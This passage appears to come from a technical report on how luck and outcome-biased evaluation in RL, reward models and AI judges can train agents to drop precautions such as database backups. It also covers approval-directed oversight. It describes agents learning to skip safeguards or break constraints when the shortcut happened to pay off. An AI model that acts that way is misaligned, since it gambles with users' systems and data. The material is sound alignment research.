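Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a value-based method that learns from fixed data and is designed to err towards low estimates. They tested the methods on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a player that put every piece in that column. In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives the best average return each method reached, over three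 seeds. The maximum is 1 in every task.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (disputed) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The figure of 0.80 conflicts with the paper's text, which gives return conditioning a score of at most 0.2 in Connect Four, or about 60% wins. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24, which suggests the text is right. ESPER scores highest whichever figure is correct. In the game 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million steps of data than with a twentieth as much, as the theory predicts.

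The researchers built these small tasks to expose the problem, and conservative Q-learning solved the gambling task just as well. ESPER also needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and it is sensitive to training settings. It doesn't solve the problem of rare losses, because a group's average is right only if the group includes losses as often as they really occur. If data loss never appears in the episodes without a backup, ESPER labels those episodes 0.

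### Later work on return conditioning

Yang and colleagues found two further weaknesses in ESPER. It checks whether an attempt's group helps predict what the agent will observe next, but not whether it helps predict the reward, so the groups can still reflect luck that affects only the reward. And if two groups with very different behaviour have the same average return, the policy mixes the two behaviours. Their method labels each attempt with a learned summary of its future, trained to exclude information about chance in both rewards and observations. It then uses a separate estimate of value to choose which summary to give the policy. On a grid where the agent often slid sideways, this method did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good player, and much better when the data were poor.

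According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that the simpler method, return conditioning, finds the best policy only under strict assumptions, including an environment with almost no randomness. Researchers have continued to work on fixes. For example, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels attempts for games against an opponent.

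### When copying success is safe

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proved a result more favourable to these methods. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, and success is what the developer actually wants, a model that exactly copies the successful attempts succeeds at least as often as the original agent, even when chance affects the outcome.

In this case, training may barely improve the model. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the agent has tried them equally often, copying its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

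An example from Yang and colleagues looks worse than it is for the same reason. A good option succeeds 90% of the time, but the original agent chose it in only 10% of attempts. In the other 90%, the agent chose a bad option that succeeds 10% of the time. Both options produced the same number of successes, so the new model chooses each half the time. That is far from ideal, but it raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, and a second round of filtering would raise it to 82%.

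Training can make an agent worse when returns vary in size and the developer counts every return above a cutoff as a success. Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably earns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and often earn close to 0 or 1. A moderately high cutoff works very well, because the reliable option nearly always exceeds it. With a cutoff close to 1, the volatile options exceed it more often than the reliable one does, and training makes the agent worse. The backup is like the reliable option, since it always earns −2 and can never earn 0.

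Russo also describes a conversion that avoids this. The developer rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the database example, this keeps 98% of the episodes with a backup and 95% of those without one. The share of backups rises only from 50% to 50.8%, and it would take about 150 rounds to reach 99%. Discarding only the episodes that end in a loss works slightly faster, but ignores how much the backup itself lowers the return. It would favour a backup that lowered the return by 6, which is more than the loss it prevents on average. The rescaled version would discourage that backup, because it would keep 94% of the episodes with it and 95% of those without.

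### Relabelling and chance

Hindsight relabelling has no cutoff, but it can still credit an action for a lucky result. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) took a task about reaching chosen places and added an action that makes the agent jump to a random place and freeze there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling treats the jump as a good way to get to that place. They proved that the standard method always overrates the jump, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting relabelled attempts, which raised success rates in a range of environments that involve chance.

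*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied relabelling to language-model agents. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, but searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the limit. AgentHER rewrites the request so that this search satisfies it, and two language models check whether it does. Training on the relabelled failures raised the success rate by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points compared with training on successes alone.

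The check does not test whether an attempt succeeded by chance. For example, a user might ask an agent to back up a database and then alter it. The agent skips the backup, and the alteration happens to be harmless. The attempt fails the original request but satisfies "alter the database", so it could become an example of how to carry out that simpler request. It could not have become one if the alteration had destroyed the data. AgentHER discards attempts with major errors, such as contradictory reasoning or catastrophic misuse of a tool, but it classes a broken constraint as minor and keeps the attempt with a lower weight.

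### Tasks with little or no luck

In mathematics, the same answer always gets the same mark, so a model that reproduces a successful solution will succeed again. Russo shows that in deterministic settings, including ordinary text generation, copying the actions from successful attempts reproduces their results. Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling is unbiased in deterministic environments if every goal can be reached from every starting point. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) adds that with right-or-wrong rewards, rejection-sampling fine-tuning increases a quantity that rises with the probability of a correct answer.

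A model can still reach a correct answer for bad reasons. To limit this, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) samples four attempts at each question and favours questions on which the retained attempts agree. Favouring agreement would do little to stop training from removing a precaution, because four unprotected database jobs all succeed 81% of the time.

A fact the agent can't observe has the same effect as chance. If a database had a hidden fault from the start that made the alteration certain to destroy it, an agent that couldn't detect the fault was still taking a gamble. Paster and colleagues make this point about conversations and driving, and it also applies to most of the work that language-model agents do with other people's systems.

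### Evidence from language-model agents

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether filtered fine-tuning makes a language-model agent drop precautions. Russo's theorem suggests that a pass-or-fail filter would not, as long as the check detects the loss. Such a filter keeps every job with a backup and 95% of those without one. But if the developer keeps only the successful attempt that used the fewest resources on each task, that will be a lucky attempt without a backup whenever there is one.

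Some filters don't lead the model to copy lucky actions. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a replication of work on language models that play mahjong, describes a filter that selects winners' data in a game with a lot of luck. In one form of the training, a teacher program supplies the moves to imitate, so the filter changes only which positions the model learns from.

As agents become more capable, they recover from more of their mistakes, which makes poor decisions harder to spot from the result. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that the chance of a rarely tried action looking good after one lucky success rose from 12.5% to 88% during training. This overstates the problem, because the estimate is the agent's success rate, which also counts good actions that succeeded. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) exposed all attempts at a task to the same tool faults so that luck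 would not determine which did better, but the results were mixed.

The most careful experiment tested agents that learn by writing notes to themselves while their parameters stay fixed. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 language models 256 invented tasks, each with two tools of known reliability. A script chose the tool and the outcome of one run, and the model wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and a record of at least 180 runs of each tool before choosing a tool for the next run.

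Lessons from unlucky failures affected which tool models chose, while lessons from lucky successes had almost no measurable effect. After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those that read an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from tasks where the record did not say that failures were independent, so avoiding a tool that had just failed was not clearly a mistake. The effect was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

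This is the opposite of what happens to the backup, where lucky successes cause the harm. One likely reason is that the models could compare a lucky success with a long record that included failures, whereas a model trained only on successful attempts has no such record. Nakayashiki also tried changing the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using identical instructions after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

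## Evaluators who know how things turned out

A checking program cannot distinguish a wise decision from a lucky one, so a developer might ask a person or another AI model to score the agent's work instead. Such an evaluator can see that the agent skipped the backup and understand that this was a gamble. But people who know how a decision turned out usually let the result affect their judgement of it, even when they believe it should not. Some ways of turning evaluators' judgements into reward average out this error, while others train the agent to drop its precautions.

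### Two biases

Outcome bias distorts an evaluator's rating of a decision, while hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable once it has happened than it really was. Suppose an agent skips the backup and the alteration destroys the data. An evaluator with hindsight bias might believe the risk had been 30%, when the agent had good grounds for thinking it was 5%. An evaluator with outcome bias might accept the 5% and still rate the decision lower than she would have if the data had survived.

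Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that hindsight bias and outcome bias can work together, because a bad outcome can make a decision seem riskier to an evaluator and also lower her rating of it directly. The two biases need different remedies. A written record of the odds may protect her from hindsight bias, but outcome bias can persist even when she knows the odds exactly.

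Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, people read scenarios and gave probabilities for different outcomes. Some already knew which outcome had occurred, and had to estimate what people without that knowledge would say, or what they would have said themselves without it. Those who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than those who did not. Knowing the outcome also changed which details they considered relevant. Similarly, an evaluator who reads an agent's log after a failure may pick out a minor warning that nobody would have noticed otherwise.

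Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a modest average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. The size of the effect varies with the material being judged. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists the usual materials as almanac questions, real-world events and case histories. A person judging an agent's log is closest to someone reading a case history.

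### Operations, gambles and decks of cards

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey gave participants the same information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities. The only additional information participants received was the result.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70. This probably understates the bias, since each student rated both versions and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier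 answer.

A later experiment used simple gambles, so raters had no reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew more than the description said, as they might with a physician. Forty students rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel.

| Decision | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
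|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | Wins | 7.5 |
| Takes the gamble | Loses | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | Would have won | 9.3 |
| Takes the $200 | Would have lost | 15.1 |

The ratings of the safe choice match the backup case most closely. The man received $200 either way, yet the students rated his decision lower when the risk he had avoided turned out to be harmless. Across all the gambles in the experiment, learning that the rejected option would have done better lowered the average rating by 5 points, while a bad result from the chosen option lowered it by about 10.

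Outcome bias can also lead evaluators to demand precautions that are not worth taking. In another of the experiments, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to start treatment only if the chance reached 20%. Even a positive X-ray would have raised the chance to only about 17%, so the test could not have affected the treatment. Students rated a physician who skipped it −1.0 if the woman was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. A developer who relies on such ratings after a failure could teach an agent to run pointless checks.

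In the last experiment, a better result was a sign of a worse decision. The 111 participants each imagined that another student had chosen between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other contained an unknown mixture of red and black. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was right if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card was evidence that the unknown deck had more red cards than the ordinary one.

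The result of the second draw always matched the first. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them again and only one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. They put more trust in the student who had made the mistake.

Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend a useful rule, that bad results are often a sign of bad decisions. A death on the operating table may also draw attention to the arguments against operating, although the evidence for this explanation was mixed. A few participants seemed to treat luck as a skill. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

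#### A larger replication

The original samples were small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one on the 8% death rate, before rating the decision. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The original estimates ranged from 0.21 to 0.53, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the design changed.

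The new design is more relevant to AI training, where an evaluator usually sees one attempt with one result and is not reminded that the same decision could have ended differently. The effect was also large among participants who said outcomes should not count, at 0.64 standard deviations, but with a wide range of uncertainty (0.21 to 1.08).

### Coaches and voters

The participants in these experiments had little at stake, while professional basketball coaches have a great deal. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price found that coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when they had been expected to lose. Whether a game ends in a one-point win or a one-point loss is mostly luck, so a coach who changes a sound strategy because of a one-point loss has learned the wrong lesson.

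*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. This may not be outcome bias in the strict sense, because many voters probably knew nothing about the preparedness spending. People can see relief arrive, but when preparedness limits the damage from a flood, the flood looks as if it was never dangerous. Politicians who want votes therefore have little reason to spend on preparedness, and an agent that learns from similar evaluators would face the same incentive.

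### When the errors cancel out

Outcome bias does not always distort training. Imagine an evaluator whose rating is partly a fair assessment of the decision and partly a reaction to the result:

rating = (1 − w) × value of the decision ex ante + w × actual return

Here w is the weight she gives to the result. Skipping the backup is worth −5 ex ante. If w is one half, she rates it −2.5 when the alteration is harmless and −52.5 when the data are lost. Both ratings are wrong, but they average −5, the correct value. The same holds for any w, because the actual return averages to the ex ante value. The errors will average out over enough episodes, as with any noisy reward that is right on average.

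Few evaluators rate on a scale like this. A rater might instead use a scale from −3 to 3, giving 3 to a fast job that went well without a backup, 2 to a slightly slower job with one, and −3 to a job that destroyed the data. If skipping the backup destroys the data 5% of the time, skipping averages 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the 2 for making the backup. Because the scale stops at −3, it has the same effect as clipping the reward. To rank the backup higher, the rater would have to deduct less than 0.3 points for the time it took.

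Errors also fail to cancel if evaluators cannot see the losses a precaution prevented. Suppose an evaluator scores each decision by how much better it did than the alternative would have. A backup then averages +3, as before, and skipping averages −3. But if a job where the backup saved the data looks just like any other successful job, the evaluator gives every backup −2, and the backup's average lead over skipping shrinks from 6 to 1.

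That is still barely enough to teach the right lesson. A backup that lowered the return by 3 instead of 2 would still be worth making, but the evaluator would give it −3 every time, while skipping it would average −2, so training would favour skipping. A precaution scored this way has to prevent an average loss of more than twice the return it gives up. If the losses caused by skipping are discovered only after the evaluator has finished, for instance when stolen data appear for sale months later, no precaution can score better than skipping it.

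### When ratings become votes

Developers often ask evaluators which of two attempts is better, since people find this easier than giving a number. They then train a reward model, a second model that assigns each attempt a score r, to predict the answers. The usual formula for this, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B win equally often, their scores are equal. If A wins 95% of the time, its score is about 2.9 higher.

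Suppose raters compare a job that had a backup with one that didn't, and always prefer the better result. They will prefer the unprotected job in the 95% of comparisons where it went well and finished with a slightly higher return, and the backed-up job in the other 5%. If the reward model is given the decision but not the result, it will score making a backup at ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, relative to skipping it, so an agent trained to get a high score will never make one.

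The size of the loss does not appear in this calculation. The table shows what happens at different levels of risk to a backup that lowers the return by 2.

| Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | True gain from the backup | Share of comparisons the backup wins | Backup's score relative to skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | +3 | 5% | −2.9 |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | +49,998 | 5% | −2.9 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | +3 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
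| 60% | 3 | −0.2 | 60% | +0.4 |

Each comparison counts as one vote, whether the difference in outcomes was trivial or catastrophic. The reward model therefore scores the backup higher whenever a loss is more likely than not, even in the last row, where the backup is not worth making. Collecting more comparisons makes the score more precise but does not correct this error.

Some raters may ignore the result and always choose the backup because it was the better decision. The backup would win most comparisons only if more than 47% of raters did this. Asking raters how strongly they prefer one attempt would help only if a strong preference counted more than 19 times as much as a weak one, since lucky jobs outnumber losses by 19 to 1.

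Showing the result to the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. The comparisons then rank lucky unprotected jobs first, jobs with a backup second and data losses last, but they don't determine how far apart the three scores should be. Skipping the backup still scores higher on average unless the gap between a backed-up job and a data loss is more than 19 times the gap between a lucky job and a backed-up one.

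Promises do even worse. If raters care only about the result and compare travellers who have already reached the city, the one who keeps the $1,000 wins every comparison. No finite difference in scores fits a 100% win rate, so the fitted difference keeps growing until something else in training limits it. In practice, many raters would probably prefer the traveller who kept his word, which is a good reason not to ask them only which result was better.

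*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the general form of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as differences in raters' tastes or, in the backup example, the luck that decided each job. It shows that when hidden context is present, standard training on comparisons ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which depends on how often an option beats the alternatives. An option that usually wins by a little can therefore rank above one with a much higher average value.

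Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each option, so that a wide range reveals the hidden context. In the backup case, this could warn a developer that the comparisons conflict, but it could not recover the size of the loss, because the raters' votes didn't record it.

### What AI judges notice

AI models now do much of this evaluation, and we might expect a careful model to look past the result. The most relevant established test is fallacy oversight, from CALM, a collection of bias tests by Ye and colleagues. The model being tested, called the judge, compares two correct answers to the same question. A language model then rewrites the better answer so that its reasoning is nonsense but its final result stays the same, and the judge compares the pair again. A judge that evaluates the reasoning should now choose the other answer.

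Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this test on 500 questions. Allowing for verdicts that change by chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, missed the broken reasoning in about 35 of 100 cases. GPT-4o, from 2024, missed it in about 1. Five models from 2026 missed it in between 2 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 10 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The same five were far more sensitive to style, changing between 29 and 38 of 100 verdicts when an answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

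This is encouraging, but the test is easy. One question asks for the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. The broken answer reaches the correct price of $1 through steps that involve a parallel universe and a count of unicorn horns. A skipped backup is harder to notice, because every step in the agent's log makes sense. Both answers in the test also have the same result, so the test does not show whether a judge would prefer a reckless success to a careful failure.

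Judges do worse when they look for harm that is separate from the result. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing an explanation, on 292 recordings of agents using websites. Experts had marked which runs succeeded and which caused unintended side effects. The best decision model ranked a successful run above a failed one about 92% of the time. The models' F1 scores for detecting side effects ranged from 6.5% to 35.3%. F1 combines the share of real cases that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%. A judge like this would reward an agent for finishing the job and often miss the damage it did on the way.

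#### Direct tests of hindsight and outcome bias

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. Models estimated how likely a result was, either before or after learning what had happened. When the later question told them to set the outcome aside, the four model set-ups tested for bias gave slightly lower probabilities than they had in advance, the reverse of hindsight bias. Removing that instruction raised estimates by 3.93 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 in one set-up of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those increases are measured from the lowered estimates, so compared with the advance estimates, Claude's rose by at most about 2 points and Gemini's did not rise.

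The situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and none involved someone making a risky decision. Judgements of blame may be different. Nakayashiki cites Almeida and colleagues, who replicated a study of legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in language models than in people.

Nakayashiki's experiment with lessons from lucky and unlucky runs is the closest there is to a direct test of outcome bias in current models. The effect varied widely between models. After reading a lesson from a run where the better tool failed by chance, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. The experiment measured which tool a model chose next, not how it would score another agent, so these figures don't show how biased a reward from the same models would be. A developer could easily test that with a version of the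 bypass case that uses an AI judge, before relying on a particular model.

### In defence of judging by results

Evaluators should give results some weight whenever they know less than the agent did. Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that evaluators knew as much as the agent, but they accept that in ordinary life a bad outcome is often a reasonable sign of a bad decision. They note that governments hold inquiries into accidents but seldom into policies that turned out well.

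A small calculation supports that habit. Suppose half of all agents inspect a database carefully before altering it and lose the data in 1% of jobs, while the other half don't inspect it and lose the data in 9%. The evaluator can't see which agents inspected. After a loss, the probability that the agent was careless rises from 50% to 90%. After a success, it falls only to 48%. So an evaluator has good reason to investigate a failure, but learns almost nothing about an agent's care from one success.

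This argument weakens as the evaluator sees more. If the log shows whether the agent inspected the database, the result adds no information about that. But a log can leave things out. For example, an agent might skip the backup because it has noticed that the system makes copies automatically, and not mention this. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when people have a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew. An agent that earns reward for convincing explanations has a similar motive.

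Results also help evaluators estimate risk. If 20 of 100 unprotected jobs end in data loss, the risk is probably well above 5%, and an evaluator should judge later decisions by the higher figure. But this does not make the earlier decisions unreasonable if the agent could not have known the risk was that high.

Another defence is that punishing people for accidents teaches them to be careful, even when they don't deserve the punishment. A company that must pay for all the damage it causes, even when it wasn't at fault, saves money by taking every precaution that costs less than the average damage it prevents. Nobody has to work out what its managers knew. Baron and Hershey also think it makes sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, partly because this may set a clearer precedent for others.

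In training, this is the averaging argument again, and it holds under the same conditions. Judging by results can work through penalties for accidents, because a penalty on an open-ended scale can count each loss in full. It can still fail when evaluators vote for the better result, because a vote doesn't record how much better that result was. The argument also doesn't cover promises that have already served their purpose, since breaking one causes no accident to penalize.

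### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy, telling evaluators to ignore the result, is unlikely to be enough for people, because most of them already think they should. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed a clear bias. In a later experiment, the researchers kept only the ratings of participants who thought outcomes were irrelevant to those ratings. Success still raised them, although by just 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. The researchers recommend reviewing a bad result from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time, which is more demanding than an instruction to ignore the result, but they did not test this.

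Language models respond better to instructions, but not reliably. The instruction in Jhang's experiment more than removed the hindsight effect. When Nakayashiki told models to judge a decision by what was known beforehand, the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the worse tool fell from 12.5% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 27.7% to 16.0%. But Qwen 3.8 Max's rate fell only from 39.1% to 33.1%, which may be chance, and Mistral Large 4 did not improve. A developer would need to check that an instruction works for the model in use, or hide the result from the evaluator.

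The law sometimes limits what judges may ask. Under the business judgment rule in American corporate law, courts generally do not consider whether a company's decision was wise, even if it ended in disaster, provided that its directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The bias can then affect fewer judgments, but a judge who knows about the disaster may still be too quick to conclude that the directors did not inform themselves properly.

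A developer could copy the idea by not penalizing a loss if the agent took all the reasonable precautions on a fixed list. This protects an agent that made a backup but was unlucky. But it doesn't penalize an agent that skips the backup if the job goes well, and it excuses poor decisions that satisfy the list.

AI advice can make human evaluators less swayed by a known outcome. The Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public policy, tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. A very accurate app reported that 15% of drivers arrived late by one route and 11% by the other. In the scenario, they had taken the better route, and half of them were told that they had got stuck behind a truck and the passenger had missed the flight. Without AI advice, learning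 of this bad luck raised the share who would choose the worse route next time by 32 percentage points. Among participants who had to consult an AI model before answering, it raised the share by only 10 points.

The real effect may be smaller. Consulting the model took time, and only 70% of that group finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI, so the people who remained may have been more patient or careful. Participants who could choose whether to open the AI showed significantly more bias than those who had to use it, and so did those whose AI encouraged them to reflect instead of giving an answer. The advice also made people more susceptible to a different bias, in which adding an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more popular.

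## Scoring the decision before the outcome is seen

The surest way to keep a result from influencing an evaluator is to collect her score before the result exists. This score is a form of approval, which is reward an overseer gives for how good an action looks. Early scoring removes luck from the reward, so it keeps training from discouraging backups as long as the overseer knows the odds. Early scoring alone is not enough to protect a promise. In both cases, the agent depends on the overseer's foresight, which can be poor or easy to manipulate.

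### Approval-directed agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around approval in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur who is overseen by a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur works from predictions.

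Christiano expected this to fail more gently than giving an agent a goal. An agent with the wrong goal may hide the mistake, whereas Arthur will accept any correction Hugh approves of. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur merely becomes a careless worker. Developers also don't have to settle in advance how Arthur should handle puzzles like Newcomb's problem, since Hugh can decide when one arises. But Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

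People still discuss the proposal. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates it from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training scheme that Christiano later developed alongside it.

The essay describes a case where the scheme fails because Hugh knows the outcome. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes Hugh already knows whether it will collapse and rates whichever action is actually best 1 and the other 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur crosses, no matter how many people a collapse would kill. Raters who vote for the better result make the same mistake about backups.

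Christiano recommends using two remedies together. First, Hugh can give a rating of 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. (Christiano calls this the best action ex ante, but this report calls it an interim judgement.) Second, Hugh can make his ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. On a scale from 0 to 1, losing the database would score 0, skipping the backup without losing the database 1, and making a backup 0.98. Skipping the backup then averages 0.95, so making one scores higher, but this works only if Hugh can rate such small differences consistently.

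The essay also lists hindsight among the resources Hugh might draw on, which fits poorly with the bridge story. However, *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) reports that Christiano, in a separate comment, treated it as crucial that the overseer sees only the action and not its consequences.

### Why the overseer must not see the result

Oesterheld asked whose decision theory an approval-directed agent ends up following, its own or its overseer's. In his model the agent takes an action a. The overseer knows everything the agent knows, and may have some extra information e. She may also observe something about the world, o. Her reward r is her estimate of U, which measures how good the world is by the designer's standards. She can calculate it in two ways:

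evidential overseer: r = E[U | e, a, o]

causal overseer: r = E[U | e, do(a), o]

E[U | …] is the average value of U given what follows the bar. An evidential overseer treats the action as evidence about other things, including what a predictor did earlier. Writing do(a) means treating the action as if someone had set it from outside, so it gives no evidence about the past. The agent can likewise predict its reward either way, maximizing E[r | a] or E[r | do(a)].

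In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor is right 90% of the time. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box.

If the overseer counts the agent's money before giving the reward, both of her formulas give the same answer, because she learns nothing more about the amount from the action. The agent's choice then depends on how it predicts the amount. A causal agent reasons that the boxes are already full or empty, so taking both always adds $1,000. An evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking the closed box alone and $101,000 from taking both.

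Now suppose the money goes somewhere the overseer can't see, and she learns only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a reward of 900,000 for taking only the closed box and 101,000 for taking both. The action directly causes the reward, so causal and evidential agents both take only the closed box. A causal overseer always rates taking both boxes 1,000 higher, so either kind of agent takes both.

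| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Causal | Either | Both boxes |
| The money | Evidential | Either | Closed box only |
| Only the choice | Either | Causal | Both boxes |
| Only the choice | Either | Evidential | Closed box only |

The general proof uses the fact that nobody can expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. The overseer's extra information therefore averages out when the agent predicts its reward, so the predicted reward is E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)].

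Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer to make the decision-theoretic judgements must have her assign the reward before she observes anything new about the world. He notes that this makes the reward less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If developers want her to look at both the action and the world, they have to make the two decision theories agree.

His model covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation, and he left open which decision theory real training methods follow. Bell and colleagues later showed that value-based learners learn to take both boxes when the reward is the money. Together, the two results suggest a remedy. An evidential overseer who sees only the choice gives a reward of 900,000 for taking the closed box alone and 101,000 for taking both, whatever the agent's policy, so even an agent trained by ordinary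 policy gradient would learn to take only the closed box.

### What early scoring does for a backup

Suppose an overseer who knows the 5% risk scores each database job before the alteration runs. She gives −2 for making a backup and −5 for skipping it, so making the backup scores 3 points higher however the job turns out.

This consistency removes several distortions. In a group of 16 attempts, half with a backup, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned the average advantage of skipping into +0.58. With early scores, the group's average is −3.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so every backup gets +1 and every skip gets −1. A filter that keeps the best half of the attempts keeps all the backups. Raters who compare a backup with a skip prefer the backup every time. Clipping rewards at −10 changes nothing, because skipping always scores −5, its average loss, instead of occasionally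 scoring −100. A 0.1% risk of losing 5,000 also scores −5 on every job, so the agent can learn to avoid it before a disaster occurs. If the agent does a trial run first, the overseer can take its result into account.

These scores depend on the overseer's estimate of the risk. The backup is worth making when the risk is above 2%. If she believes it is 1%, she will score making the backup 1 lower than skipping it on every job. Because she never finds out how the jobs end, more training only makes the agent more certain to skip it. Outcome-based reward is much noisier but would eventually reveal her mistake.

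Oesterheld's warning about slow learning therefore applies mainly when the overseer is unsure of the odds. If she knows them, scoring before the outcome is seen should speed up learning, because her score for an unprotected job never varies, while the return from one has a standard deviation of about 22.

### Promises need an earlier viewpoint

Early scoring does not protect promise-keeping in the same way. For each action that requires a sacrifice, the table shows how much better it scores than its alternative, depending on when the overseer judges it.

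| Costly action | Ex post | Interim | Ex ante, as a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup before a harmless alteration | −2 | +3 | +3 |
| Backup before a destructive alteration | +98 | +3 | +3 |
| Paying Omega after tails | −100 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Paying the driver once in the city | −1,000 | −1,000 | +979,010 |

An overseer who scores the payment to Omega before any money changes hands already knows that the coin fell tails, because Omega asks for money only on tails. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing at that point, so she will favor refusal whichever theory she uses, even if later events are hidden from her. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an evidential overseer only has to avoid looking in the boxes, because nothing else has revealed the prediction.

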